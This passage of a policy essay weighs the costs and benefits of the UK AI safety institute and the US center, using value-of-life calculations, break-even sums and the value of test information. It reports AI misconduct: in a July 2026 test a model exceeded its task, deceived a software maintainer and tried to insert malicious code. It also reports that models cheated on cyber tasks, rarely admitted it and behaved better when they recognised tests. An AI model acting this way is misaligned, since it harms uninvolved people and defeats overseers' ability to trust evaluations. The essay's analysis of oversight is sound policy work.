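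Counting publications is a worse measure. The institute's website lists about 40 posts from January to late October 2026, or roughly £1.3 million each. That gives an announcement of a partnership with Microsoft the same weight as a test of a new model, and it leaves out everything the institute tells companies and ministers in private. No one can calculate the cost of finding the flaws in OpenAI's products, because neither institute has published how many people worked on them.

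Official measures of success don't solve the problem. The science secretary, Kendall (2025), told a Commons committee in a letter how her department, DSIT, would judge its work. Her measures for her priorities included the value of life sciences companies and the share of civil servants in digital jobs, but none was specific to the institute. For research programmes in general, she mentioned patents, publications, citations and private investment. The persuasion paper would count as a success by those measures, but a repaired safeguard would not count.

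Kendall also cited an estimate that every £1 spent on public civil research brings £8 in net economic benefits in the long run. Using it to turn the institute's £60 million into £480 million a year would mean very little, because the estimate is an average for research that helps the economy grow and the institute's main purpose is to prevent losses. The National Audit Office, which examines government spending, judges value for money partly by whether a programme achieves its intended outcomes. For the institute, that would mean tracing a sample of its findings to see who received each one, what they changed and how soon. Auditors with access to confidential records could do this even if the public could not.

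### A test that went wrong

Testing can also create risks. In July 2026 a model that the UK institute was testing went beyond its task and tried to get malicious code into a real software project, partly by deceiving a maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and the institute has found no resulting harm.

The institute had given the models internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards to measure what a capable attacker could do. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), models took actions outside their task in 10 of 122 runs. Nine of those 10 were among the 43 runs of Anthropic's Mythos 5, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms. The actions began on 25 July, but nobody was watching the tests as they ran. The institute's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped the tests within about an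 hour.

Some of the causes were ordinary mistakes. In several runs, faulty instructions made the task appear unsolvable by the intended route. The institute had also accepted the risk of open internet access when models were weaker, and was slow to reconsider as they improved. In some cases, only an alert member of the public prevented the model from succeeding. The test put uninvolved people at risk, and the institute's budget doesn't include that risk.

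The institute paused its most dangerous cyber tests and resumed most evaluation work at about the start of October, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). By then it had tightened its controls on internet access and introduced live monitoring. It went about two months without some of its most important tests, and the work took up the time of its own staff and of experts from the National Cyber Security Centre.

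The incident also produced some of the institute's most valuable evidence. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations. Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for thinking that the people it was targeting were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though less often. These findings are a strong reason to test how models behave as well as what they can do. But the institute learned of this behaviour partly by accident, and a better-run test could have revealed it without involving strangers.

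### Models that recognise tests

A model may behave better when it detects signs of a test than it would in ordinary use. Safety tests may therefore be least informative about the most capable models, which matter most, because those models are likely to be better at detecting clues such as fake names or overly neat tasks. AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* calls tests of whether models will misbehave "still nascent".

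The institute has tried to make its tests harder to recognise. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes a test that imitates the use of a model inside an AI company. None of the models studied could reliably tell records of the test from records of real use. The problem looked worse in December, when *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) reported that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. The two studies used different models and methods, so they don't measure a trend, but a good result from the later model deserves less trust.

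Newer Claude models attacked less often than Mythos 5 when testers replayed the scenario from the July incident. Anthropic and the institute disagree on whether the improvement came from better training or from the models' awareness of the test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). If it came from awareness, the newer models may be just as dangerous as Mythos 5 outside a test.

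Models can distort tests of ability too. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reported that all five models in the institute's study of cyber tasks had cheated, and that few admitted it when questioned. Testers who don't notice the cheating may credit a model with a skill it lacks. They can also underestimate a model by stopping a test too early. The institute has found that agents solve harder tasks when given more computing power, so a test that allows too little can make a dangerous model look harmless.

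How much a passed test should reassure a minister depends on the share of dangerous models the test catches. Suppose one new model in ten is dangerous, and safe models always pass. If the test catches 90% of dangerous models, only about 1% of the models that pass are dangerous. If dangerous models usually recognise the test and behave well, so that it catches only 10% of them, about 9% of the models that pass are dangerous. That is barely below the original 10%, so the minister has learned almost nothing. The test could even do harm if the minister or the developer relaxes other precautions because the model passed.

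An institute that tests a model for a few weeks before launch would miss any behaviour that appears only after months of real work, however large its budget. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that Anthropic saw the model's most worrying behaviour only after a 24-hour review had ended and its own staff had started using the model. The article argues for releasing models in stages and monitoring them in use.

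### What the companies would have found anyway

AI companies search for many of the same flaws as the institutes. Apart from the institutes' testing, OpenAI's staff and outside partners spent more than 5,000 hours testing the safeguards for GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent. Anthropic pays members of the public who report flaws. Some of the flaws that government testers found would have been found without them.

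The companies could help settle this by publishing how far the institutes' findings overlap with their own. Suppose an institute finds 12 flaws in a product, the company finds 20, and six are on both lists. The institute has added six flaws that the company missed. The overlap also gives a rough estimate of the total, by a method biologists use to count fish in a lake. The company found half of the institute's 12 flaws, so it probably found about half of all the flaws, which suggests a total of 40. Together they found 26, which would leave about 14 unfound. The true number would probably be higher, because both teams will tend to find the easy flaws first.

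Even that comparison would be hard to make for each institute separately, because Anthropic credits many of the discoveries to "government red-teamers" without saying which country they worked for. Dividing the credit matters if Congress or the Treasury wants to know what its own institute added, since British testers might have found the flaws that the American center found, or the reverse.

Companies can also find serious failures on their own. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of cyber tests and found three incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. None of them came from the UK institute's tests. But Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says that the search missed some records, which the company found in August while gathering material to share with METR. Those records contained a fourth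 incident. A later search of 481 million records found no others as serious.

Anthropic found the fourth incident because an outsider was about to look, so a count of METR's discoveries would leave it out. An institute can have the same effect. If a company checks its model more carefully because government testers are coming, the testers will find fewer flaws, and the institute will look less useful even though it has made the model safer. But if the company cuts its own testing because the government will do it for free, the institute will find more flaws while adding less protection.

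## What is a small cut in catastrophic risk worth?

Cutting every American's risk of death by 0.01 percentage points is worth about $330 billion if each life is valued at $10 million, a figure US agencies commonly use. Economists who apply this method to AI conclude that governments should spend far more on preventing a catastrophe. But their estimates depend on guesses about how likely a catastrophe is and how much spending would reduce that risk, and none of these economists has measured the effect of an AI safety institute.

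### How governments put a price on safety

When a government straightens a dangerous road, it makes everyone who drives there slightly safer without knowing whose life it will save, so it asks what people would pay for that added safety. Suppose each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to remove a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying this year. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average the change would save one of them. Economists call the $10 million the value of a statistical life, though it is not a price at which anyone would agree to die.

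For one person, the formula is:

*willingness to pay = value of a statistical life × change in the probability of death*

US agencies mostly estimate the value of a statistical life from how much more employers pay for dangerous jobs, while European agencies tend to use surveys. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* reports that the US Department of Transportation used $11.8 million in 2021, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million. British transport officials use roughly £2 million, so they value the same improvement in safety at about a quarter of the American figure.

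### Jones's estimate

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones applies the formula to AI. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the roughly $85,000 the American economy produces per person each year. But that sum protects perhaps 40 years of remaining life, and people could spread the payments over time. If the danger comes once in the next 10 to 20 years, Jones thinks spending 5–10% of income a year could be appropriate, before accounting for how well the spending works.

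This extrapolates beyond the evidence, because the $10 million figure comes from people's choices about risks of around 1 in 10,000, and Jones applies it to a risk a hundred times larger. The same multiplication implies that a person would pay $5 million to avoid a 50% risk, but hardly anyone has that much money. As the amount grows, people have to give up things that matter more to them, so what they will pay rises more slowly than the risk. Jones's full model allows for this. The problem is also much smaller for a single institute, which would probably change each person's risk by less than 1 in 10,000.

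Jones's second argument compares AI risk with Covid-19. Americans gave up about 4% of a year's GDP, or $3,400 each, in response to a disease that killed around 0.3% of them. Under the formula, removing that risk completely would have been worth $30,000 per person. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least as large, so similar spending might be worthwhile. Jones concedes that the pandemic was short and that nobody has shown 4% was the right amount. The comparison shows how much people will give up when they are frightened, but it doesn't show how much safety they got in return, because the deaths happened despite the spending.

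The formula gives the value of removing a risk completely. To find out how much to spend, Jones needs to know how much risk each dollar removes, and he assumes this relationship:

*remaining risk = unremovable risk + removable risk × (1 − e)^(years of GDP spent)*

Here *e* is the share of the removable risk that spending a year's GDP would eliminate. In Jones's baseline case, the total risk is 1%, half of it is removable, and *e* is also one half. Spending a year's GDP would therefore cut the risk from 1% to 0.75%, and spending a second year's would cut it to 0.625%. Jones chose these values as reasonable starting points because he had no data to estimate them.

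In the model's baseline case, the best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. Jones then ran 10 million simulations that varied the total risk (0–2%), the removable share (0–100%), *e* (0–0.99), the value of life ($5–15 million) and the time until the danger arrives (5–20 years). The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65% of the simulations, without counting future generations. Counting one future generation as large as the present one raised that figure to 84%.

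The best level of spending was zero in 33% of the simulations and between zero and 1% of GDP in fewer than 2%, so the result is nearly always either a huge programme or none. Starting from the baseline, the best level falls to zero if the removable share or *e* is five times smaller, or if the total risk is 0.1%. The 65% depends on the ranges Jones chose, so it is not the probability that a large programme would be worth its cost.

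The March 2025 version of the model also seems to undercount the cost, apparently because it compares the benefit with one year of lost consumption when the spending lasts ten. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years uses up almost 1.6 years of GDP. The risk falls by a third of a percentage point, which at Jones's own valuation is worth about 0.4 years of GDP, or a quarter of the cost. With all ten years included, the first dollar buys only about 40 cents of benefit in the baseline case, and the best amount to spend is nothing.

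This doesn't mean that safety spending is wasteful, because the assumed relationship leaves out cheap early gains. In the model, the first billion dollars removes hardly any more risk than the hundredth billion, but a sensible government would fund the best projects first. Jones also gives a shortcut based on a different guess, that spending 1% more would reduce the risk by at least a ten-thousandth of its level. On that guess, Americans should spend about 1.8% of one year's income. Spread over ten years, that is about $50 billion a year, or 5,000 times the US center's budget. Jones considers both guesses plausible, even though the first leads to spending nothing.

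### What a planner would give up

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, imagine a planner who decides for all of humanity in a world where advanced AI has taken over the economy and growth is much faster than today. There is a 1% chance that everyone dies immediately and, if they survive, a 1% chance that everyone dies 50 years later. The planner would give up at least 10% of consumption every year, forever, to eliminate both risks.

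The planner buys complete and permanent safety, which no research programme can guarantee, and pays for it out of a rapidly growing income. If the economy grows by 30% a year and the planner discounts the future at 3% a year, the planner would accept a 25% cut in consumption. An economy growing that fast would make up the loss in about a year. A government with ordinary growth would find the same sacrifice far more painful.

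The result assumes that each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to people's welfare, however rich they already are. Growiec and Prettner consider this conservative, because most studies find that extra wealth matters less to people than that. Under this assumption, the planner should accept up to a 45% chance of immediate extinction in exchange for 30% growth. If welfare instead levels off as people get richer, at a rate the economists call realistic, the limit falls to 0.28%. They warn that little is known about how people's attitudes to ordinary financial risks carry over to extinction. They also suspect that people would accept a risk to their own lives more readily than the same risk to everyone at once, and a value of life estimated from wages can't capture that difference.

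Growiec and Prettner say the 1% case matches the low estimates of Yann LeCun, an AI scientist who dismisses fears of extinction. But they list LeCun's estimate as below 0.01%, and in their scenario illustrating it, the chance that AI takes over is 0.5%. Their planner starts paying after the takeover, so someone who shared LeCun's view would pay far less today.

Expert estimates of the risk run from LeCun's to more than 95%, a range so wide that it can justify almost any budget. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) respond to this lack of consensus with the precautionary principle, which holds that governments shouldn't wait for scientific certainty before acting against an irreversible harm. They argue that international law already obliges states to act on the risk of extinction from AI. This gives governments a reason to act, but a treasury still has to decide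 how much to spend.

A precise risk estimate may have no better basis than a vague one. The physicist Arthur Compton reportedly told a magazine interviewer that he would have stopped the first atomic bomb tests if the chance of destroying the world was above three in a million, and that calculations put it slightly below. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, found no such estimate in the scientists' analysis. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, suggested that Compton had made the number up.

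Another objection is that safety measures can delay AI's benefits. The law professor John McGinnis argued in *Accelerating AI* (2010) that heavy regulation would sacrifice those benefits, including help with foreseeing other disasters, and that governments should fund research on safe AI instead. Delay might not reduce risk, either. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) cites research in which faster progress lowers the total risk because protective technology arrives sooner. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a single AI company and finds that slower development gives safety researchers more time, but also prolongs people's exposure to each generation of dangerous models and makes customers wait for better ones.

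The same formula also applies to the harm from delay. Suppose AI medicine would save 100,000 American lives a year. A month's delay would lead to about 8,300 deaths, so it would be worthwhile only if it reduced each American's risk of death by more than about 1 in 40,000. This is a serious drawback for a licensing system that holds up every model, but a much smaller one for the UK institute and the US center, which can't block a release.

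### The case that ignores future generations

Many longtermists, who prioritize protecting the distant future, argue that extinction would be uniquely bad because it would prevent countless people from being born. Shulman and Thornley object that this argument could justify extreme sacrifices today for a tiny improvement in humanity's chances of survival, and that voters would reject such sacrifices. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending far more on reducing catastrophic risk than governments do now.

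They start from published estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the risk over the next century at 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war. Together these imply about a 1.85% chance of a global catastrophe in the next decade, which they define as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They then propose a ten-year American programme against all three dangers, at a cost of less than $400 billion, and value it with deliberately cautious figures:

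1. The programme lowers the chance of a catastrophe over the decade by 0.1 percentage points.
2. A catastrophe would kill at least five people in nine, so each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 points. Across 330 million people, that saves 181,500 lives on average.
3. At $7 million each, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. Discounting at 7% a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion, still well above the cost.

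About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive. With Shulman and Thornley's preferred figures (a 0.5-percentage-point cut in risk, $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate), the benefit is about $8 trillion, or 20 times the cost.

The first premise is the weakest. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking readers to imagine many worlds like ours and to agree that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. That may well be true, but it is a judgement, and with the cautious figures a cut half as large would not be worth the cost. The result also depends on the value placed on life. American health researchers often use a threshold of $50,000 per year of healthy life, which Shulman and Thornley consider out of date. At that threshold, the 0.1-point cut is worth about $206 billion, half the programme's maximum cost.

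AI safety and governance might account for up to $10 billion of the programme's itemised costs, which total about $320 billion. Most of the rest is for protection against pandemics, such as prototype vaccines and a network that monitors waste water for new diseases. Whether the programme as a whole passes the test therefore doesn't show whether the AI part is worth its cost.

Shulman and Thornley count only American lives, although the programme would protect people everywhere. In their example, a $1 trillion project that also cuts the risk by 0.1 percentage points would cost more than the $646 billion it is worth to the United States, but it would be worthwhile for a group of countries that shared the bill. Smaller countries have even less reason to pay alone. Britain has about a fifth of the US population and a lower official value of life, so the same cut in global risk is worth only about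 a twentieth as much to Britain. A Treasury that counted only British lives would spend too little on its institute from the world's point of view, unless other governments contributed.

Each of these calculations also treats one danger as the main claim on people's income. If ten catastrophes each justified giving up 15% of income, preventing them all would take 150%. Martin and Pindyck showed in *Averting Catastrophes* (2015) that a project can be worth its cost on its own and still not belong in the best overall plan, because every large project leaves people poorer and makes their remaining money more valuable. Projects can also reduce each other's benefits. In an example from Shulman and Thornley, safer laboratories or an early warning network would each, alone, cut a 1% risk from engineered diseases by half a percentage point. Once the network exists, safer laboratories cut the risk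 by only another quarter of a point. A £60 million institute is too small to make a country noticeably poorer, but its benefits could overlap with those of other safety work.

### Posner's particle collider

The American judge Richard Posner did a calculation of this kind in his book *Catastrophe* (2004). A few people feared that a particle collider on Long Island, which smashed atomic nuclei together, might create a form of matter that would consume the Earth. Physicists had strong theoretical reasons to think this impossible, but Posner assumed a chance of 1 in 10 million a year for ten years. He put the loss from human extinction at $600 trillion, or about $500 trillion after discounting. He valued the research at $2.1 billion, based on an annual figure that he admitted was arbitrary. On these assumptions, the collider's costs, including this risk, exceeded its benefits by $100 million.

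In *The Black Hole Case*, Johnson (2009) changed two of Posner's inputs to show how little the answer meant. He raised the value of the research from $250 million to $350 million a year and lowered the value of a life from $50,000 to $35,000. The collider now had a net benefit of $1.1 billion. Johnson seems to have left out Posner's allowance for future generations, but the net benefit would still be about $950 million with it.

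| Inputs | Research benefit | Cost of the collider | Expected loss from a disaster | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posner's | $2.1 billion | $1.7 billion | $0.5 billion | −$0.1 billion |
| Posner's, with half the chance of disaster | $2.1 billion | $1.7 billion | $0.25 billion | +$0.15 billion |
| Johnson's | $3.0 billion | $1.7 billion | $0.18 billion | +$1.1 billion |
| Posner's, with $5 million a life | $2.1 billion | $1.7 billion | $30 billion | −$29.6 billion |

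The last row leaves out future generations and discounting. It uses the $5 million per life that Posner took from studies of dangerous jobs. He cut this to $50,000 because he thought people would pay proportionately far less to avoid tiny risks. Johnson objects that a death is equally bad however unlikely it was, and that people who ignore tiny risks are making a mistake. An institute that reduces everyone's risk by one in a billion is worth what the formula implies if Johnson is right, and much less if Posner is.

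Posner's answer changes sign so easily because his costs and benefits are almost equal. Shulman and Thornley's preferred estimate is less sensitive to errors. It puts benefits at 20 times the cost, so the programme would still be worthwhile if one input were ten times too optimistic. It would not be worthwhile if two inputs were, and the size of the risk and the effect of the programme are both uncertain enough to be wrong by that much.

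The size of the loss can be a bigger problem for the estimate than its probability. Suppose a loss of $1 billion has a 1 in 10 chance, and each loss ten times larger is half as likely. The $1 billion loss adds $100 million to the expected loss, the $10 billion loss adds $500 million, and the $100 billion loss adds $2.5 billion. The total grows without limit, so it depends entirely on the largest loss the analyst includes. Statisticians call such a distribution fat-tailed. In work on climate change, the economist Martin Weitzman showed in 2009 that under some assumptions the expected loss from a fat-tailed risk is infinite. A society that took this literally would give up nearly everything to reduce one such risk slightly, and it would have the same reason to do so for every other.

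Johnson uses the collider to show the same problem. If the end of the world is an infinite loss, even a one in a trillion chance of it is infinitely bad, and no physicist can measure the difference between that chance and zero. Jones avoids infinity, as do Shulman and Thornley, by using a finite value for each life and, in their main calculations, counting few or no future people. This keeps their sums usable, but the answer then depends partly on whom they decide to count.

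### The missing evidence on institutes

All of these economists assume how much safety spending reduces risk, and newer work has the same limitation. In one of Gan's scenarios, extra computing for safety research cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, but Gan assumes how quickly such research makes AI safer.

None of their calculations includes an AI safety institute. Jones considers spending on anything that reduces the risk, and Shulman and Thornley consider spending on AI safety and governance research in general. A dollar spent on an institute's testing could do more or less good than a dollar spent on research into making AI safe.

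At $10 million a life, removing a 1% risk of death for every American is worth $33 trillion. If an institute removes a thousandth of that risk, its work is worth $33 billion, and if it removes a millionth, $33 million. The work could be worth nothing if companies would have fixed the same flaws anyway. Nobody has estimated how much the repairs to OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards changed the chance of a catastrophe. A break-even calculation can show how small a reduction in risk would justify an institute's budget, but not whether the institute achieves that reduction.

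## How can an institute's insurance value be estimated?

The US center would pay for itself if it cut every American's yearly risk of death by about 3 in a billion. The UK institute would need to cut every Briton's yearly risk by about 4 in ten million. Nobody can observe changes in risk that small, even though both targets look easy to meet, so estimating what an institute achieves means multiplying several guesses together. Under one plausible set of guesses, the UK institute's benefits only slightly exceed its costs.

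### The break-even sum

The calculation is:

*break-even cut in yearly risk = yearly budget ÷ (population × value of a statistical life)*

Jones values a life at $10 million, which makes the lives of 340 million Americans worth $3,400 trillion. Dividing the center's $10 million by that gives 2.9 in a billion. The current figure in the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) is $14.2 million per life, which lowers the result to 2.1 in a billion.

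British officials take their value for a prevented death from the transport department, under HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026). The workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), publishes its own in *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'*, which puts a fatal injury at £2.264 million in 2025 prices. Of that, £1.694 million is for the loss of life itself and the rest is for costs such as lost production. At £2.264 million each, the lives of 69 million people are worth £156 trillion, so the UK institute's £60 million would break even if it reduced the probability of losing all of them by 3.8 in ten million.

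The British threshold is about 130 times the American one because the UK institute has eight times the budget, protects a fifth as many people, and values each life at less than a third as much. A body with eight times the money should achieve more, so the gap doesn't show that the US center is better value.

Expressed as average lives saved per year, the same break-even thresholds are about 27 British lives for the UK institute and one American life for the US center. Because the threshold is an average, the UK institute would also break even if it saved nobody for 99 years and 2,650 people in the hundredth.

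Most disasters would kill far fewer people than the whole population, and the smaller the loss, the more an institute has to reduce the risk to justify its budget.

| Loss from the disaster | Cut in yearly probability that justifies £60 million |
|---|---|
| £1 billion | 6 percentage points |
| £10 billion | 0.6 points |
| £100 billion | 0.06 points |
| £1 trillion | 0.006 points |
| Everyone in Britain (£156 trillion) | 0.00004 points |

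If the yearly chance of a £10 billion disaster is 5%, the institute must prevent about one in eight such disasters to justify its budget. If the chance is below 0.6%, even preventing all of them wouldn't be enough. But the institute works on several dangers at once, so its total value can include the benefits from each.

HM Treasury calls a break-even figure a "switching value", the point at which a change in one assumption stops a proposal being good value. Officials must calculate switching values for the option they prefer. If they can't express a benefit in money, they can work out how large it would have to be for the proposal to be good value, then use past evidence to explain whether that is likely. No such evidence exists for AI catastrophes. The Treasury also accepts that a national security project's contribution is sometimes impossible to measure, and says departments usually judge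 defence proposals by what each option achieves for its cost. An official could therefore defend the institute without putting a cash value on its work, but would still have to say what it achieves.

### A chain of guesses

One way to estimate what the institute achieves is to split it into steps:

*cut in yearly risk = yearly chance of disaster × chance the institute finds the problem when others would not × chance the finding changes a decision × share of the harm avoided*

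Each step assumes that the previous one has happened. Suppose, for illustration, that the yearly chance of a disaster that would kill everyone in Britain is 0.1%, and the other three numbers are 5%, 10% and 10%. The product is 5 in ten million, which is worth £78 million a year to Britain, or £1.30 for each £1 of the budget.

The table changes one number at a time by a factor of ten. The bottom row gives the yearly benefit, which is the same whichever number changes because the benefit is the product of all the numbers.

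| | Ten times lower | Illustrative case | Ten times higher | Lowest value that breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of disaster | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 0.077% |
| Institute finds what others miss | 0.5% | 5% | 50% | 3.8% |
| Finding changes a decision | 1% | 10% | 100% | 7.7% |
| Share of harm avoided | 1% | 10% | 100% | 7.7% |
| Benefit to Britain | £7.8 million | £78 million | £780 million | £60 million |

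If any one of the four numbers is ten times too high, the UK institute costs nearly eight times what it is worth. With the same four numbers, the US center's work would be worth $1.7 billion a year, and the center would still be worth its cost if two of the numbers were ten times too high, but not if three were. The numbers are probably too generous for the US center, which has a fraction of the UK institute's staff, and the full value of preventing the same disaster can't be counted for both institutes.

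The evidence for the numbers is uneven. The repairs at OpenAI and Anthropic show that findings can change decisions, but neither company has said how many of the flaws its own staff would have missed. METR's doubt that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk suggests that others still have something to find, but that finding it will be hard. The yearly chance of disaster has to be estimated by judgement.

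The estimate depends as much on the size of the disaster as on any of the four numbers. A global catastrophe that just met Shulman and Thornley's threshold of 5 billion deaths would kill roughly five people in nine. If it killed the same share of Britons, the benefit in the illustrative case would fall to £43 million, below the cost. The Treasury also requires officials to correct for optimism, because projects usually deliver less than their planners expect. Cutting the original illustrative benefit by a quarter would also bring it below the cost.

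Wide uncertainty pushes the estimate the other way. Suppose each of the four numbers is equally likely to be ten times higher or ten times lower than in the illustrative case. The UK institute then breaks even in 11 of the 16 possible combinations. The median result is still £78 million, but the average is £51 billion, and 96% of that comes from the single combination in which all four numbers are high. In that combination, a £60 million institute halves a 1% yearly chance that everyone in Britain dies. An average reported alone therefore mostly reflects how likely the analyst thinks this extreme case is. Anyone who finds the case absurd would give it much less than a one in 16 chance, which would lower the average.

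### What a test result is worth

Information is valuable only if it could change what somebody does. Suppose one new model in ten is dangerous. Releasing a dangerous model causes £1 billion of harm on average, while holding a model back for repairs costs £200 million and removes the danger.

Without a test, releasing every model costs society an average of £100 million per model, which is less than the £200 million needed to repair each one. A perfect test would allow the developer to repair only the dangerous models, at an average cost of £20 million across all models. The test is therefore worth £80 million per model, before subtracting the cost of running it.

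| Test | Average cost per model | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | £100 million | – |
| Catches 10% of dangerous models | £92 million | £8 million |
| Catches 90% of dangerous models | £28 million | £72 million |
| Catches all of them | £20 million | £80 million |

If repairs cost £1.2 billion instead, accepting the harm would be cheaper. The same perfect test would then be worth nothing, because nobody would hold back even a model they knew to be dangerous.

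The developer usually decides whether to release a model, but it doesn't pay for all the harm the model causes. If it would bear only £100 million of the £1 billion, with the rest falling on hospitals, banks and other victims, it would release a dangerous model rather than spend £200 million on repairs. The test would again be worth nothing unless a government, a court or customers changed the developer's decision. A legal power to halt a release could therefore make the same test far more valuable.

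An institute that can reliably show a model is safe also saves money by preventing needless delay, a saving that the chain of guesses leaves out. Suppose three models in ten were dangerous and releasing them all would cost an average of £300 million per model. Without a test, it would be cheaper to repair every model for £200 million each. With a perfect test, only the three dangerous models would need repair, which would cut the average cost to £60 million and save £140 million per model.

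### Paying before the danger arrives

The chain also treats each year separately, so it leaves out option value, the worth of having an institute ready when it is needed.

Suppose that in five years the world will learn whether AI is seriously dangerous, and that there is a 20% chance it is. If it is, a working institute would prevent £2 billion of harm over the following five years. Building one takes five years and costs £300 million, and running it for another five costs the same again. Leaving out discounting, the government has these choices:

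| Plan | Expected cost | Expected benefit | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait, and start building if the danger appears | £60 million | £0, because it is ready too late | −£60 million |
| Build now and run it for ten years whatever happens | £600 million | £400 million | −£200 million |
| Build now and close it in five years if there is no danger | £360 million | £400 million | +£40 million |

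A treasury that considered only a fixed ten-year programme would reject the institute. The institute becomes worthwhile if the government can close it after five years, because there is an 80% chance of saving the second £300 million. Waiting is useless here only because an institute takes a long time to build. If the government could hire a ready-made team on the day the danger appeared, waiting would have a net value of £340 million and would be by far the best plan.

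The example also suggests that the early institute does not need to be large. Suppose a core team costs £100 million for the first five years and could expand quickly enough to prevent £1.5 billion of the harm. Its expected cost is £160 million and its expected benefit is £300 million, for a net value of £140 million, more than three times the full institute's. Option value is a good argument for keeping skilled people, working tools and access to companies, but a weaker one for producing as many tests as possible now.

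The Treasury recommends this kind of analysis for projects that are very uncertain or hard to reverse, but warns that guessed probabilities can make the answer look more precise than it is. In the example, the full institute stops being worthwhile if the chance of danger falls from 20% to below about 18%, and nobody can estimate the chance that precisely. The calculation also assumes that a warning will arrive before the harm and that the government will close the institute if it turns out not to need it. If the catastrophe is the first sign of danger, the early spending helps only if the institute was already studying that danger.

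### The premium for bad times

Insurance is worth more than the average loss it covers because it pays out when people are poorer and need the money more. This is why homeowners willingly pay more in premiums than they expect to claim.

Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent report for the Treasury, recommend a standard measure of how quickly extra money loses its worth as people get richer:

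*worth of an extra £1 = (income ÷ normal income)^−1.25*

If a disaster cuts incomes by 10%, an extra £1 is worth as much to people as £1.14 in normal times. If it halves incomes, an extra £1 is worth £2.38. These values apply to slightly reducing the damage. Preventing the disaster altogether is worth less per pound of loss avoided, £1.07 for the 10% loss and £1.51 for the 50% loss, because the first pounds people lose matter less to them than the last.

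The premium is therefore modest unless the disaster makes the whole country much poorer. It also applies more clearly to economic losses than to deaths, because people impoverished by a disaster would pay less for their own safety, even though each pound would matter more to them.

Freeman and Groom would include the premium in the discount rate, which reduces the value of later benefits. Most public projects do best when the economy is doing well, so their benefits come when people need them least. Freeman and Groom recommend discounting these benefits at 3% a year for the first 30 years. In exceptional cases, they recommend 1.5% for projects that bring the most benefit in bad times, and they suggest that pandemic protection and defence might qualify. A similar case can be made for an AI safety institute. A benefit of £100 million in ten years is worth £74 million today at 3% and £86 million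 at 1.5%, an increase of 16%. That increase wouldn't make up for an estimate of the benefit that was ten times too high.

Freeman and Groom's proposal might add nothing to the estimated value of lives saved. Under current rules, the Treasury already discounts effects on life and health at 1.5%, compared with 3.5% for most other benefits. The proposal would abolish the separate health rate, but an institute that mainly saves lives would keep the 1.5% rate for a different reason.

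A special rate also gives every department a reason to describe its preferred project as insurance. Several respondents to Freeman and Groom's survey worried about political interference or gaming if rates varied with a project's risk. Norway allowed different rates from 1999 to 2014, then stopped, partly because government sectors had applied them inconsistently.

The premium is also in doubt because a catastrophe might come after AI has made people much richer. If incomes had doubled and a disaster then destroyed 30% of them, people would still be 40% richer than today. An extra £1 would be worth only as much to them as 66p is to people today, so the premium would become a discount. Insurance against AI disasters is therefore worth most to people who expect the harm to come before the growth in incomes.

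### How an institute could do harm

Everything so far assumes that an institute doesn't increase risk. That assumption can fail because people don't always use results sensibly. In the example of the test, the results can't leave a developer worse off if it uses them sensibly, because it can always ignore them.

A test that catches only 10% of dangerous models is worth £8 million per model. Suppose developers treat a pass as proof of safety and monitor their models less closely, so that a dangerous model that passes causes £1.1 billion of harm instead of £1 billion. Nine models in 100 are dangerous and pass, so the extra harm averages £9 million per model, which is more than the test is worth. If the test caught 90% of dangerous models, the extra harm would be only £1 million per model, against a benefit of £72 million. False reassurance is therefore mainly a problem with weak tests. Models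 that recognise when they are being tested make tests weaker, so they can reduce the institute's value as well as its accuracy.

False alarms cost money too. If the weak test also failed 5% of safe models, and developers repaired every model that failed, the unnecessary repairs would cost £9 million per model and again outweigh the benefit. A developer that knew how poor the test was would do better to ignore it.

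Politics can have a similar effect. Ministers might suppress an inconvenient finding, or press testers to be more lenient with a national champion than with its foreign rivals. If nobody outside government sees the results, the chance that a finding changes a company's or hospital's decision may fall close to zero while the cost stays the same. A captured institute can be worse than no institute if a company uses its approval as a defense against lawsuits, or if a government uses its existence to justify not passing a law that would have worked better.

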